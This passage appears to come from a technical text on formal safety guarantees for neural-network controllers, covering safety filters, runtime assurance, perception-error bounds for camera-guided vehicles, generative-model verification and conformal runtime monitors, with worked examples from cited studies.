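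This example uses the original controller, validated for x between −1 and 1, with actions limited to between −0.7 and 0.7. At x = 0.9 the controller outputs u = 0.2, perhaps because of a training fault. The next state would be 1.08 + 0.2 + w, which could reach 1.68. To keep it at or below 1 under the worst disturbance, u must be at most −0.48. The filter therefore projects 0.2 to −0.48, the nearest action that meets this limit. If the controller had output −0.63, as its formula −0.7x implies, the filter would have left the action unchanged.

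Because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the controller, the filter need not confine the state to the region where someone validated the controller. It could use the largest range within which the motor can keep the state. As in the clipping example, no filter can guarantee a return from beyond 1.5 with actions of at most 0.7. With the range from −1.5 to 1.5 as the safe set, the filter would change the proposed action of 0.2 only to 0.02. However, the network would then receive states between 1 and 1.5, where nobody knows what it will propose, so the system would stay safe but might not do anything useful there.

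Engineers call the general architecture runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a performance-driven primary controller followed by a mechanism that overrides it when necessary. The paper treats reference governors as a related but separate architecture. In its opening example, the primary controller is a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

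The designers of that system did not have to model the pilot. For the same reason, engineers can retrain or replace a neural network without verifying the mechanism again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

A filter of this kind needs an invariant set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis finds the largest such set, but it becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions, according to the survey in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). A predictive safety filter, a method associated with Wabersich and Zeilinger, replaces the large set with a plan. At every step, it considers sequences of N actions that keep the state within its limits and bring it to a small terminal set, and picks the sequence whose first action is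 closest to the proposed action.

If the filter starts with a valid plan, it has one at every later step, because it can always reuse the rest of its old plan and add one action that keeps the state in the terminal set. This is the same induction as for predictive controllers. The controller's proposal influences which valid plan the filter chooses, but the proof does not depend on it. With disturbances, the filter must again plan with tightened limits.

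A longer plan allows the state to go further. In the one-number system, if the terminal set is the range from −1 to 1 and the backup pushes back with the full 0.7 outside it, the largest state that is certain to return within N steps is 1.5 − 0.5/1.2^N. This is 1.08 for one step, 1.30 for five and 1.42 for ten, and it approaches but never reaches the motor's limit of 1.5.

### Running for longer than in training

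*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search for a plan with a simulation. At each step, the shield computes where the learned controller's action would take the system, then simulates up to N steps of a fixed backup controller from there. If the simulated system reaches an invariant set without leaving the safe states, the shield allows the learned action. Otherwise it uses the backup controller, which combines a network trained to bring the system close to rest with a linear controller that holds it there.

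Bastani tested this in simulation on a cart that must move right at a set speed while balancing a pole to within 0.15 radians of upright. Bastani trained the networks on 200-step runs and gave the shield a 100-step lookahead. Over 100 test runs of 200 steps, the learned controller was perfectly safe without the shield. When the runs were extended to 1,000 steps, the unshielded controller still moved the cart far, but the share of visited states in which the pole was within its limit fell to essentially zero. With the shield, that share stayed at 100%.

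This is a state shift, because the longer run carried the system into states that 200-step training had never penalised, while the cart and the sensor stayed the same. A shield without the recovery network was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the small region where the linear controller can hold it.

The 100% is a measured result. The theorem covers deterministic systems with polynomial equations, and the cart-pole's equations are not polynomial. Bastani therefore verified the linear controller on a polynomial approximation, and concedes that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in that case.

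### Checking a whole plan from the network

A filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step loses much of the speed gained by using a network. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training the network to output a predictive controller's complete plan instead of only its first action. A single forward simulation shows whether the plan respects all limits and ends in the terminal set. If it does not, or if the new plan has a worse objective value than the previous one, the system continues with the previous plan, which remains valid by the induction above. The comparison of objective values ensures that the system converges to its target.

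They tested this on a simulated two-state reactor, a benchmark that Hertneck and colleagues had also used, and on a ten-state quadcopter flying near a wall. For the quadcopter they trained on 9.6 million points, which is only about five per axis, compared with roughly 67 per axis in the coverage calculation for the four-state reactor. That is too few for a proof by coverage, and the network produced a valid plan from only 72% of the test states. The guarantee still holds because the check does not require an error bound.

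| | Reactor, 2 states | Quadcopter, 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| How often the previous plan was used | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Of these, new plan broke a state limit | 0.2% | 72.5% |
| Of these, new plan had a higher cost | 99.9% | 40.6% |

The last two rows overlap because a plan can fail for more than one reason. In one run, the quadcopter crashed into the wall when the network alone controlled it, but using three steps of the previous plan was enough to steer past the wall. Running the network and the check together took about 0.2 milliseconds per step, around four orders of magnitude less than solving the predictive controller's problem.

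Unlike the guarantees in the previous section, this worst-case guarantee assumes that the system follows its equations exactly, with no disturbance. Hose and colleagues trained the network on a controller with a safety margin, but only to make the network's plans pass the check more often. They leave model errors to future work.

### Whether the filter does all the work

A perfect safety record is little evidence that the learned controller works well if the filter overrides it all the time, and one might then as well discard the network and keep the backup. Counting interventions is the natural test, but their causes matter. On the reactor, the filter used the previous plan almost half the time, almost always because of cost. The network's plan broke a state limit in about 0.1% of all steps on the reactor and 5.9% on the quadcopter. The quadcopter's network therefore did most of the flying,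 but it still needed the filter, since without it about one run in seven ended in a violation.

The number of interventions also depends on the size of the safe set. At x = 0.9 in the one-number system, the filter intervenes on a proposal of −0.2 if its safe set extends to 1, but not if it extends to 1.5. Wabersich and colleagues built a simple switching filter around a linear controller for an inverted pendulum and gave the filter torques chosen to break the limits. The pendulum stayed safe, but the filter's safe set covered only a small part of the permitted states, and the motor command switched rapidly between the proposal and the backup.

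Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained five reinforcement-learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, both with bounded disturbances. They compared three kinds of filter that used the same precomputed invariant set. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a randomly drawn safe one, projection swaps it for the nearest safe one, and masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. None of the filtered learners left the safe set, while the unfiltered ones still broke limits after training converged.

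Replacement earned higher rewards on the quadrotor than projection or masking, averaged over the algorithms, and it intervened significantly less often than projection. This is surprising because projection changes each action as little as possible. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a projected action often lies on the border of the safe actions, which leaves few safe actions at the next step. In the one-number system, every action between −0.6 and 0.6 keeps the state between −1 and 1 when x = 0. When x = 0.9, the safe actions run from −0.7 to −0.48. After projection to −0.48, the state may reach 1, where the safe actions run only from −0.7 to −0.6. A few bad proposals in a row therefore leave the controller only a narrow range of actions. Small numerical errors at the border also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the filter needed a fallback.

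Interventions became rarer when training penalized the learner for each one. With this penalty, both replacement and projection reached higher rewards than the average of the unfiltered learners. This is the best answer to the objection, because it suggests that a network can learn to choose actions the filter doesn't need to change. However, the evidence comes from two small simulated systems, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail elsewhere if the learner learns to exploit the reward.

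### Filters without a model

All the filters so far predict the next state from known equations. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) works without such equations by limiting how far a new controller may depart from an old one with a known safety record. Each controller samples its actions from a distribution that depends on the state. In any state, the new controller may make no action more than α times as likely as the old one does. At each step, a filter projects the new controller's distribution onto the closest one that satisfies this limit.

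Each step can then make a given sequence of events at most α times as likely, so T steps can make it at most α^T times as likely. This holds for every unsafe sequence, so if the old controller fails with probability at most ε, the new one fails with probability at most ε × α^T.

In a simulation by Cloete and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 trial runs with the old controller gave a bound of 0.009 on its failure probability. For episodes of at most 21 steps, the bound for the new controller rises to 0.1 at α = 1.12 and reaches 1, where it guarantees nothing, at about α = 1.25. Over the same range, upper bounds computed from 1,000 test runs stayed near 0.025. The guarantee is therefore valid but far too loose, and it allows little improvement, since at α = 1.12 the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner. Cloete and colleagues had already cut the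 control frequency tenfold to keep the number of steps small. With 100 steps, even α = 1.05 would push the bound above 1.

The theorem also covers a changed system, provided that no transition becomes too much more likely than before. This helps when disturbances become somewhat more frequent, but not when the new system allows transitions that were impossible before, because the ratio of new to old probability is then infinite.

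Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead learns the equations from data and estimates their uncertainty. The shield lets the learned controller act if the backup controller can then return the system to an invariant set with probability at least 1 − ε_t. The sum of the failure probabilities for the individual steps bounds the failure probability for the whole run, whether or not failures are independent. For example, a total of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. The guarantee requires bounded disturbances, known sensor noise, a well-calibrated model, and a backup controller with a matching invariant set from the start. Establishing these conditions with certainty requires considerable prior knowledge of the system.

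### Offering a different goal

A reference governor needs numerical commands so that it can move part of the way toward the requested one. A household request such as putting a cup on a particular shelf has no obvious halfway point. Safe ALTernatives (SALT), a framework for robots that pursue goals set by a person, applies the idea of a safety filter to the goal instead of the action. Before use, its developers train a network to estimate whether the robot's existing controller would reach a given goal safely. When a person's request fails this test, the robot suggests similar goals that pass.

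The developers tested the method on simulated indoor navigation and on tabletop tasks with a robot arm. It was less pessimistic than a monitor that measures the controller's uncertainty without simulating the consequences, and its suggestions consistently matched what people found acceptable. Suggesting a new goal is also more transparent than silently replacing the person's goal, since the person can refuse. But the test for goals is itself learned, and it may be wrong about the same unfamiliar requests for which the robot needs it. The induction proofs for governors and filters would apply only if someone could bound the test's error.

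### A wrong model or a wrong state

Worst-case filters, like the earlier worst-case proofs, need a correct model, bounded disturbances and the true state. Even a modest error in the model can matter a lot. Suppose the motor in the one-number system weakens and delivers only 80% of each action. Its maximum effort falls from 0.7 to 0.56, and the largest state it can hold against the worst disturbances falls from 1.5 to 0.8. A filter that still uses the old model will let the state reach 1, where even full effort cannot stop those disturbances from pushing the state further out.

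To detect such faults, a filter can monitor whether recent transitions fit the model, as in work by Fulton and Platzer that Krasowski and colleagues describe. Here the monitor would compute w as the observed next state minus (1.2x + u) and raise an alarm if the result exceeded 0.4. But with the action −0.48, the weak motor shifts this figure by only 0.096, so the monitor would raise an alarm only if the real disturbance exceeded 0.304. It may therefore miss the fault until the disturbance is already large.

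The filter can account for sensor errors if they have a known bound. Suppose the reading may be off by up to e. A reading of 0 then means a true state anywhere between −e and e, and the filter has to choose an action that is safe for all of them. This shrinks the range of safe actions from a width of 1.2 to 1.2 − 2.4e. At e = 0.25, half of the range is left. At e = 0.5, only one safe action remains, so the learned controller has no influence on the choice. Any larger e makes the guarantee impossible.

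Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe autonomous system also needs a verified perception module, one whose errors stay within known bounds. The manufacturer can usually supply such a bound for a dial or a position encoder, but someone has to prove it for a network that estimates the state from camera images.

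## Steering by camera when the scene does not change

When a network estimates a car's position from dashboard camera images, its error depends on where the car is. The network may be accurate near the places where the developers collected images and badly wrong elsewhere, so nobody can state a maximum error without also bounding where the car goes. But the car steers by the network's estimates, so it stays near the places where the developers collected images only if those estimates are good.

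In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues found a condition that resolves this circular problem. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

### Two bounds that depend on each other

The system is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Hw, and the designers know A, B and H. At state x the camera takes the image z = q(x), where the function q is unknown and depends on the scene, the lens and the light. A perception map p is a learned function that estimates part of the state, such as the position, from the image. Its output is p(z) = Cx + e, where Cx is the true value of that part and e is the perception error. A linear controller uses p(z) like any noisy sensor reading.

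One bound limits how fast perception gets worse. At the training states, the error is at most e0. Within a radius r of a training state, the error changes by at most S per unit of distance from it. So

error ≤ e0 + S × (distance to a training state).

The other bound limits how far errors can push the system. Let d be the planned distance, meaning the furthest the system would get from the training states if its measurements were perfect. Let G be the furthest that measurement errors of size at most 1 can push the state, in the worst possible sequence. In a linear system these effects add up, so

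distance ≤ d + G × (largest error).

The one-number system from the earlier sections has G = 1.4. With the action −0.7(x + e), its next state is 0.5x − 0.7e + w. A constant error of size 1 shifts the state by a total of 0.7 after one step, 1.05 after two and 1.225 after three, and the total approaches 1.4.

Let E be the largest error. Putting the second bound into the first gives E ≤ e0 + S(d + G × E). If S × G is below 1, we can collect the terms in E:

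E ≤ (e0 + S × d) / (1 − S × G).

The same substitution in the other direction gives the largest distance:

D ≤ (d + G × e0) / (1 − S × G).

Proving that the state stays within r of the training data, where the bound on S applies, takes induction over time steps as well as algebra. The state at any step depends only on errors made at earlier steps. If those errors were all within the bound for E, the state is now within the bound for D. If that bound is at most r, the bound on S applies here too, so the new error is also within the bound for E. The argument then repeats at the next step, provided that the system started close enough to the training data.

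Dean and colleagues write e0 as R₀, G as the norm of the response Φ_xe, and d as the norm of x̂ − x_d. Their Theorem 4.2 requires G ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + e0/r), which is the condition D ≤ r rearranged. In the December 2019 version, the numerator of the theorem's error bound is d + e0, but the steps of the proof give e0 + S × d. The printed bound is valid but looser when S is below 1, and too small when S is above 1.

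### How the bound grows

Take S = 0.4, G = 1.5, e0 = 0.1 and d = 0.2, with all distances in metres. At the planned distance of 0.2, the perception error can be 0.18. An error of that size can push the system out to 0.47, where the error can be 0.288, which can push it to 0.632, and so on. Each round adds 60% of what the previous round added, because S × G = 0.6. The error therefore converges to 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.45 and the distance to 0.35 / 0.4 = 0.875. The perception map must satisfy its slope bound out to at least that radius, more than four times the planned distance. (The printed formula would give an error of 0.75.)

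A more sensitive controller raises G. With the other three numbers unchanged, the bounds become:

| G | S × G | Largest error | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 2.25 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 4.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.96 | 4.50 | 11.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | no bound | no bound |

In practice, the guarantee stops holding before the last row. If the developers collected images only along one lane, no perception map's slope stays small eleven metres from where those images were taken.

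Dean and colleagues prove that, although bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, the condition that S × G be below 1 cannot be relaxed for a certain class of systems. If it fails, some error function with slope S makes the target unstable. For example, suppose the camera in the one-number system under-reads the position by five sevenths, so S = 1/1.4 and the reading is only two sevenths of x. The controller then applies −0.2x, and without disturbances the next state is 1.2x − 0.2x = x. The state no longer returns to zero, and with any stronger under-reading it grows.

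Designers can lower G by choosing a different controller, but there is a limit. In the one-number system, an error of size e can completely hide a state of size e, which grows to 1.2e by the next step. So no linear controller has a G below 1.2, and the theorem cannot apply to a perception map with S above 0.83. A controller that reacts less to measurement errors may also follow its target less closely, which increases d. Dean and colleagues include the radius condition as a constraint when they compute the controller, so the optimisation balances a lower G against a larger d. For a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints, d depends on how far the waypoints are from the training data and from each other.

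As with the networks that imitate a predictive controller, the controller's design restricts the inputs, here by keeping the camera where its images resemble the training images.

### Why the number of pixels does not matter

In a fixed scene, the camera takes exactly one image at each state, so the proof only has to cover those images, not every combination of pixel values. If the image depends only on two position coordinates, the perception map receives only a two-dimensional family of images, at any resolution. The perception error is then a function of the state, and both S and the distance to the training data are measured in state space.

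Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling extra states around each training state and taking the steepest slope they observe. Sampling at spacing ε out to radius r takes about (r/ε)^n samples per training state, where n is the number of state dimensions. If r is ten times ε, that is 100 samples for two dimensions and 10,000 for four. The number of samples grows with n as it does in the coverage grids for predictive controllers, and it does not depend on the camera's pixel count.

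The steepest slope may lie between samples, so the estimate needs a margin. If Ŝ is the steepest observed slope, the true maximum S is at most Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + L × ε/τ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the error function and the steepest slope occurs farther than τ from the training state. If Ŝ = 0.4, ε/τ = 0.1 and L = 0.6, S could be as high as 0.5, which raises the error bound in the example from 0.45 to 0.8. L and τ cannot be determined from the samples, so they have to be assumed. The certificate for the four-state reactor had a similar weakness because it also relied on a sampled slope.

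All of this requires a single, fixed map from state to image. After a sensor shift such as a change of weather, the old samples give no information about the new e0 and S. One could add the sun's height to the state and sample over it, but steering cannot move the sun back towards its position in the training data. Dean and colleagues allow for some variation, such as random pixel noise or changes in brightness, if the perception map's response to it has a known bound.

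The error must also change smoothly as the camera moves. When a car passes the corner of a building, a large part of the image changes suddenly. If the estimate jumps too, no finite S describes the jump.

### The driving simulations

Dean and colleagues tested the method on synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and on 800-by-600-pixel dashboard camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both, the object followed a periodic path under simplified dynamics, with a four-dimensional state made up of independent position and velocity along each of two axes.

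They used a linear perception map for the circle. For the driving images, they compared a small convolutional network, trained on about 30,000 images, with visual odometry, which matches features in each new image to stored images with known positions. The odometry needed only about 200 stored images. For all three maps, the measured error grew with distance from the training data roughly as the theory assumes.

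Over 200 simulated runs per setting, controllers designed with the radius condition stayed in a bounded neighbourhood of the training data. Two standard designs, one assuming random measurement noise and the other a fixed bound on the error, drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. Neither accounts for errors that grow with distance from that data. All the designs started with the same perception maps, so the difference came from the controller.

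Visual odometry can violate the smoothness assumption when it matches the wrong features. The runs that used it were still safe, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Treating the estimate as true

A simpler approach, called certainty-equivalent control, is to make the perception map accurate throughout a region and then use its output as if it were the true position. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, first show that a small average error is not enough to keep the system stable. In their example, the perception map is perfect throughout a range except at a single point, where it returns zero. It also returns zero everywhere outside the range. A sequence of commands sends an unstable system to the bad point, where the controller acts on the wrong position and the state leaves the range. The controller then acts as if the position were zero while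 the state grows without limit. The average error over the range is still zero, because a single point has no weight in an average.

They therefore prove a bound on the perception map's error that holds, with high probability over the training data, for every image taken in the region. During training, a simple but noisy second sensor measures the position while a controller drives the system to states spread evenly over the region. The perception map compares a new image with the training images and averages the recorded positions of those that look similar. The system stays in the region if the planned path leaves enough room at the edges for the effect of the map's error.

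The gap to a controller with perfect perception shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training images and p is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. Halving the gap therefore takes about 64 times as many images for p = 2, and about 1,000 times as many for the full position and orientation of a camera, p = 6. The resolution does not appear in this rate either. The constants in the rate depend on two Lipschitz constants, one for how sharply the image changes with position and one for how sharply position changes with the image. For p = 2, doubling the product of the two multiplies the minimum number of images by 64.

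Dean and Recht tested this in CARLA with 300-by-400 images and 2,000 training points. A simulated drone looked down from 40 metres and trained on circles with radii between 35 and 45 metres. It then successfully followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 metres. When the half-axes were 32 and 40 metres, part of the path lay outside the sampled ring. The errors grew until the drone left the region altogether, and it did not recover even though perception briefly returned.

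A simulated car failed even though its planned path lay inside the sampled region. Its camera image depended on its heading as well as its two position coordinates, and the training data had sampled headings too sparsely. A mapping system (SLAM) that kept adding new images while driving followed the same path successfully, but the theorem covers only a fixed perception map.

The proof covers the image-to-position map within the region, and it extends to the real system if the scene stays fixed and no two relevant states look the same. Dean and Recht consider it reasonable to assume that states look different in surroundings with many visible features, but this assumption would fail in a long, uniform corridor.

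### A safety filter with a margin for perception

The next method assumes the error bound and builds it into a safety filter. It applies to nonlinear systems whose motion depends linearly on the action. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if h falls no faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as h does, so the state can approach the edge but not cross it.

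*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible perception error. Suppose a cart at position x has velocity equal to the action u, and there is a wall at x = 2. If h = 2 − x is the distance to the wall and may decrease at a rate of at most h, the ordinary filter requires u ≤ 2 − x. If the camera may be wrong by 0.25, the new filter requires u ≤ 2 − 0.25 − (estimated x). At an estimate of 1.5, this limits the speed to 0.25 instead of 0.5, which is still safe if the cart is really at 1.75. In systems where the effect of an action depends on the state, the margin also grows with the size of the action.

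The theorem proves that the true state never leaves the safe set, provided that each state produces exactly one image, each image identifies one state, and the error bound holds for every image. It does not show how to obtain that bound. Dean, Taylor and colleagues propose to obtain it by sampling, which again requires the assumptions about smoothness and a fixed scene.

The theorem also requires the filter's output to vary continuously with the measurement, at a locally bounded rate, but the paper leaves showing that the optimisation does this to future work. When no action satisfies the condition, engineers often let the filter violate it with a large penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies at those moments. The test system was a simulated Segway.

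### Proving safety on generated images

The methods so far learn a map from images to states. Verification needs the opposite map, from each state to the images a controller could receive there. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of real images mathematically. A common substitute is a second network that generates images.

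Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The controller receives greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Even images this small have 128 dimensions, whereas the aircraft's state has only two, its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error.

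The generator was trained on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taken along 200 metres of runway. Its inputs are the two state variables and two latent variables between −1 and 1, which represent everything else that changes the view, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input creates one network that takes these four inputs and outputs a steering angle.

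The verification then proceeds in three steps:

1. Divide the range of states into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to bound the steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values can produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find all cells the aircraft could reach next, and trace which cells can lead off the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centreline within a few seconds. The proof allows the latent values to change arbitrarily from step to step, so it also covers sequences of images that no camera would record. The bounds are conservative, so a cell that passes is safe, but a cell that fails may be safe too.

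This is a worst-case guarantee for every image the generator can produce. It holds on the runway only if the generator can produce every image the camera will take. To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. These distances help to compare generators, but they do not extend the guarantee to images outside the verified set, which include any real image at a distance above zero. The training images also came from a simulator, so even if the generator could reproduce all of them exactly, real images might still look different.

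### Allowing for images the generator misses

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, add the missing connection between generated and real images by explicitly assuming that, for every state and visual condition, some latent values produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. They verify the controller on all images within ε of any generated image. If this assumption holds, this larger set contains every real image, so the states they checked include every state the real system can reach.

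The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over visual conditions but relies on a random sample of starting states. Hoeffding's inequality extends the result from the sample to all starts, as in Hertneck and colleagues' test of the chemical reactor. Ma and colleagues sampled 2,000 starts, so with 95% confidence, the share of all starts that are safe for K steps is at least the share verified in the sample minus about 0.03. Even if every sampled start passes, the guarantee covers only about 97% of starts. It also assumes that later starts come from the same distribution as the sample and that the equations of motion are exact, and it does not extend beyond step K.

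They also trained controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising wide bounds on the reachable states and concentrating on starting states that were hard to prove safe. This gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier training methods in simulated taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city.

The assumption about images is much harder to check than the share of safe starts. Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduced each image in a test set, and found that the average squared error fell quickly as they gave the generator more latent variables. Their search may miss the best values, so the true average could be lower. But the theorem needs a bound on the error for the worst image, and, as in Dean and Recht's example, the average can be low even when the error at a single point is large enough to cause a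 failure. For the miniature city, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt the generator from the driving simulator. The formal result for the physical car therefore depends on whether the adapted generator can come within ε of every view the car will encounter.

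## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing in new weather

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway, and these estimates guided the steering. Each of the 20 runs began on a clear morning, and rain started after 20 seconds. The estimates deteriorated as soon as the rain began, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run.

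The network learned from 40,000 labelled images, all taken on clear mornings. The error bounds of Dean and colleagues do not apply here because they require a fixed scene. In rain, the camera's images differ from the training images even when the aircraft is on the centreline, so limiting the aircraft's position cannot keep the images similar to those used in training.

Sinha and colleagues therefore restrict when the controller may use the images. The controller follows the network's estimates until a monitor raises an alarm, then stops the aircraft without using the camera. They prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if the alarm comes in time, and bound the probability that it comes too late.

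### How much error the controller tolerates

The designers first choose a perception error set, which contains every error they will tolerate. For the aircraft, the set allows errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. A larger error in either counts as a perception fault.

As long as there is no fault, a robust predictive controller treats the errors as bounded disturbances, as tube MPC does. It plans from the estimate x̂, which differs from the true state by an error e. One step later, the estimate is

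x̂⁺ = f(x̂ + e, u, w) − e⁺.

The true state x̂ + e follows the law of motion f, under the action u and the disturbance w, and the next image brings a new error e⁺. For each step of a plan, the controller computes every state the aircraft could reach under any tolerated errors and allowed disturbances, all of which must lie within 6 metres of the centreline.

A larger error set makes alarms rarer, but the controller must drive more cautiously because it always has to allow for larger errors.

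### States that are safe without the camera

After a fault, the position estimate may be wrong by any amount. The aircraft still has an accurate speed reading, but that isn't enough to determine where it is on the runway. The controller therefore needs to bring the aircraft to a state in which control no longer depends on its position.

Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set as a robust invariant set under a recovery policy that uses only the sensors that still work. For the aircraft, the set contains all states in which it stands still on the runway, and the recovery policy is to do nothing. For a delivery drone, the set could contain all states in which the drone has landed in a field.

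Some systems have no recovery set. One example is the one-number system from the earlier sections, where next x = 1.2x + u + w and w is at most 0.4 in size. Without a sensor, the controller's choice of u cannot depend on x. If x could be anywhere in an interval of width W, then one step later it could be anywhere in an interval of width 1.2W + 0.8. The interval always grows, so no bounded set is invariant. This system would need a brake or a second sensor.

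### Keeping a fallback plan ready

A recovery set helps only if the aircraft can still reach it when the camera fails. The controller therefore computes two plans at every step, both with the same first action. The nominal plan is for carrying out the task. The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that still work, despite any tolerated errors and disturbances. The controller takes the shared first action, then recomputes both plans at the next step.

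If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the newest estimate is no longer reliable. The aircraft has already carried out the first action of a fallback plan computed from the previous estimate, so the controller follows the rest of that plan and then switches permanently to the recovery policy.

As long as the monitor raises no alarm, a new fallback plan always exists. The proof uses the same induction as for safety filters, with the recovery policy supplying the added last step. The theorem requires that both plans exist at the start, that the monitor raises no alarm at the first step, and that every error before the alarm lies within the tolerated set. Under these conditions, the aircraft respects all limits at every step, whatever the network outputs after the alarm.

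The fallback plan limits how fast the aircraft can normally taxi, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the aircraft brakes in a straight line at 2 metres per second squared, with no other disturbances. When the estimate places it on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, it may actually be 1.3 metres to one side and heading 7 degrees outward. It then has 4.7 metres of runway left on that side and drifts 0.12 metres sideways for each metre it travels, so it must be able to stop within 39 metres. This limits its speed to about 12 metres per second. If the estimate places it 3 metres off the centreline, only 1.7 metres may remain, and the limit falls to 7.5 metres per second. With a tolerance of 2.5 metres and 10 degrees, the limit would be 9 metres per second even when the aircraft appears to be on the centreline.

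Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated drone that must cross a busy road. If its vision fails, it must land somewhere other than the road. At first the drone keeps a landing site on the near side within reach. It slows down, and once it finds a plan that is certain to reach the far side, it switches to a landing site there and crosses. A second controller, which flies normally and looks for a fallback only after the vision fails, crash-lands on the road. These runs used a perfect monitor, so they test only the planning.

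The worst-case calculation is exact for linear systems with limits of a simple form. For nonlinear systems, Sinha and colleagues suggest approximating it by checking a finite number of randomly drawn disturbances and errors, though this may miss the worst combination.

### Conformal prediction with nine faults

The theorem requires an alarm no later than the first fault. The monitor has no access to the true position error during operation, so it relies on an anomaly score computed from the images. Sinha and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on images from the same clear mornings as the perception network, and use its reconstruction error as the score because this error tends to be larger on unfamiliar images. The score is a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to be high whenever the position error is large.

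Conformal prediction turns such a score into an alarm with a known miss rate. Suppose that engineers have recorded nine faults, with these anomaly scores:

0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.90.

A tenth fault now occurs, from the same source as the other nine. Before its score is known, each of the ten faults is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new score therefore has a 10% chance of being below 0.31, in which case a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.31 or above misses the fault. With the threshold at 0.38, the monitor has a 20% chance of missing the fault, because it does so if the new score is among the lowest two of the ten. In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of n recorded scores, the miss rate is k/(n + 1), apart from ties.

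The argument requires only that the new fault was equally likely to fall at any place in the list. It does not depend on the network's size, the number of pixels or the shape of the distribution.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of nine faults that the engineers might have recorded. The threshold could be too high if the nine faults they recorded happened to have high scores. The true miss rate exceeds 20% if all nine scores fall in the upper 80% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%. More data reduces this risk. With 99 faults and the threshold at the tenth lowest score, the average miss rate is still 10%, but its standard deviation falls from 9 percentage points to 3.

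Sinha and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the rule. Their miss rate is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where the designer chooses δ and the second term allows for rounding. A total risk of 10% requires at least 10 recorded faults, 5% requires 20, and 0.1% requires 1,000. With fewer faults, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the target.

The guarantee holds even if the score is a random number unrelated to the error, but the aircraft then hardly moves. The monitor would have to raise an alarm on 90% of all images to catch 90% of faults, so the chance of getting through ten images without an alarm would be one in ten billion.

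### From single images to a whole run

The images within a run are not independent. If it rains in one image, it almost certainly rains in the next, so engineers learn little more about other runs from a hundred images of one rainy run than from a single image. The ranking argument fails if engineers count each image as a separate sample.

The controller stops using the estimates after an alarm, so safety depends only on whether the alarm comes by the time of the first fault. Sinha and colleagues therefore take one score from each calibration run that has a fault, at the moment the error first leaves the tolerated set, and none from the other runs. If the weather and other conditions of each run are drawn independently, these scores are independent too, even though the images within each run are not.

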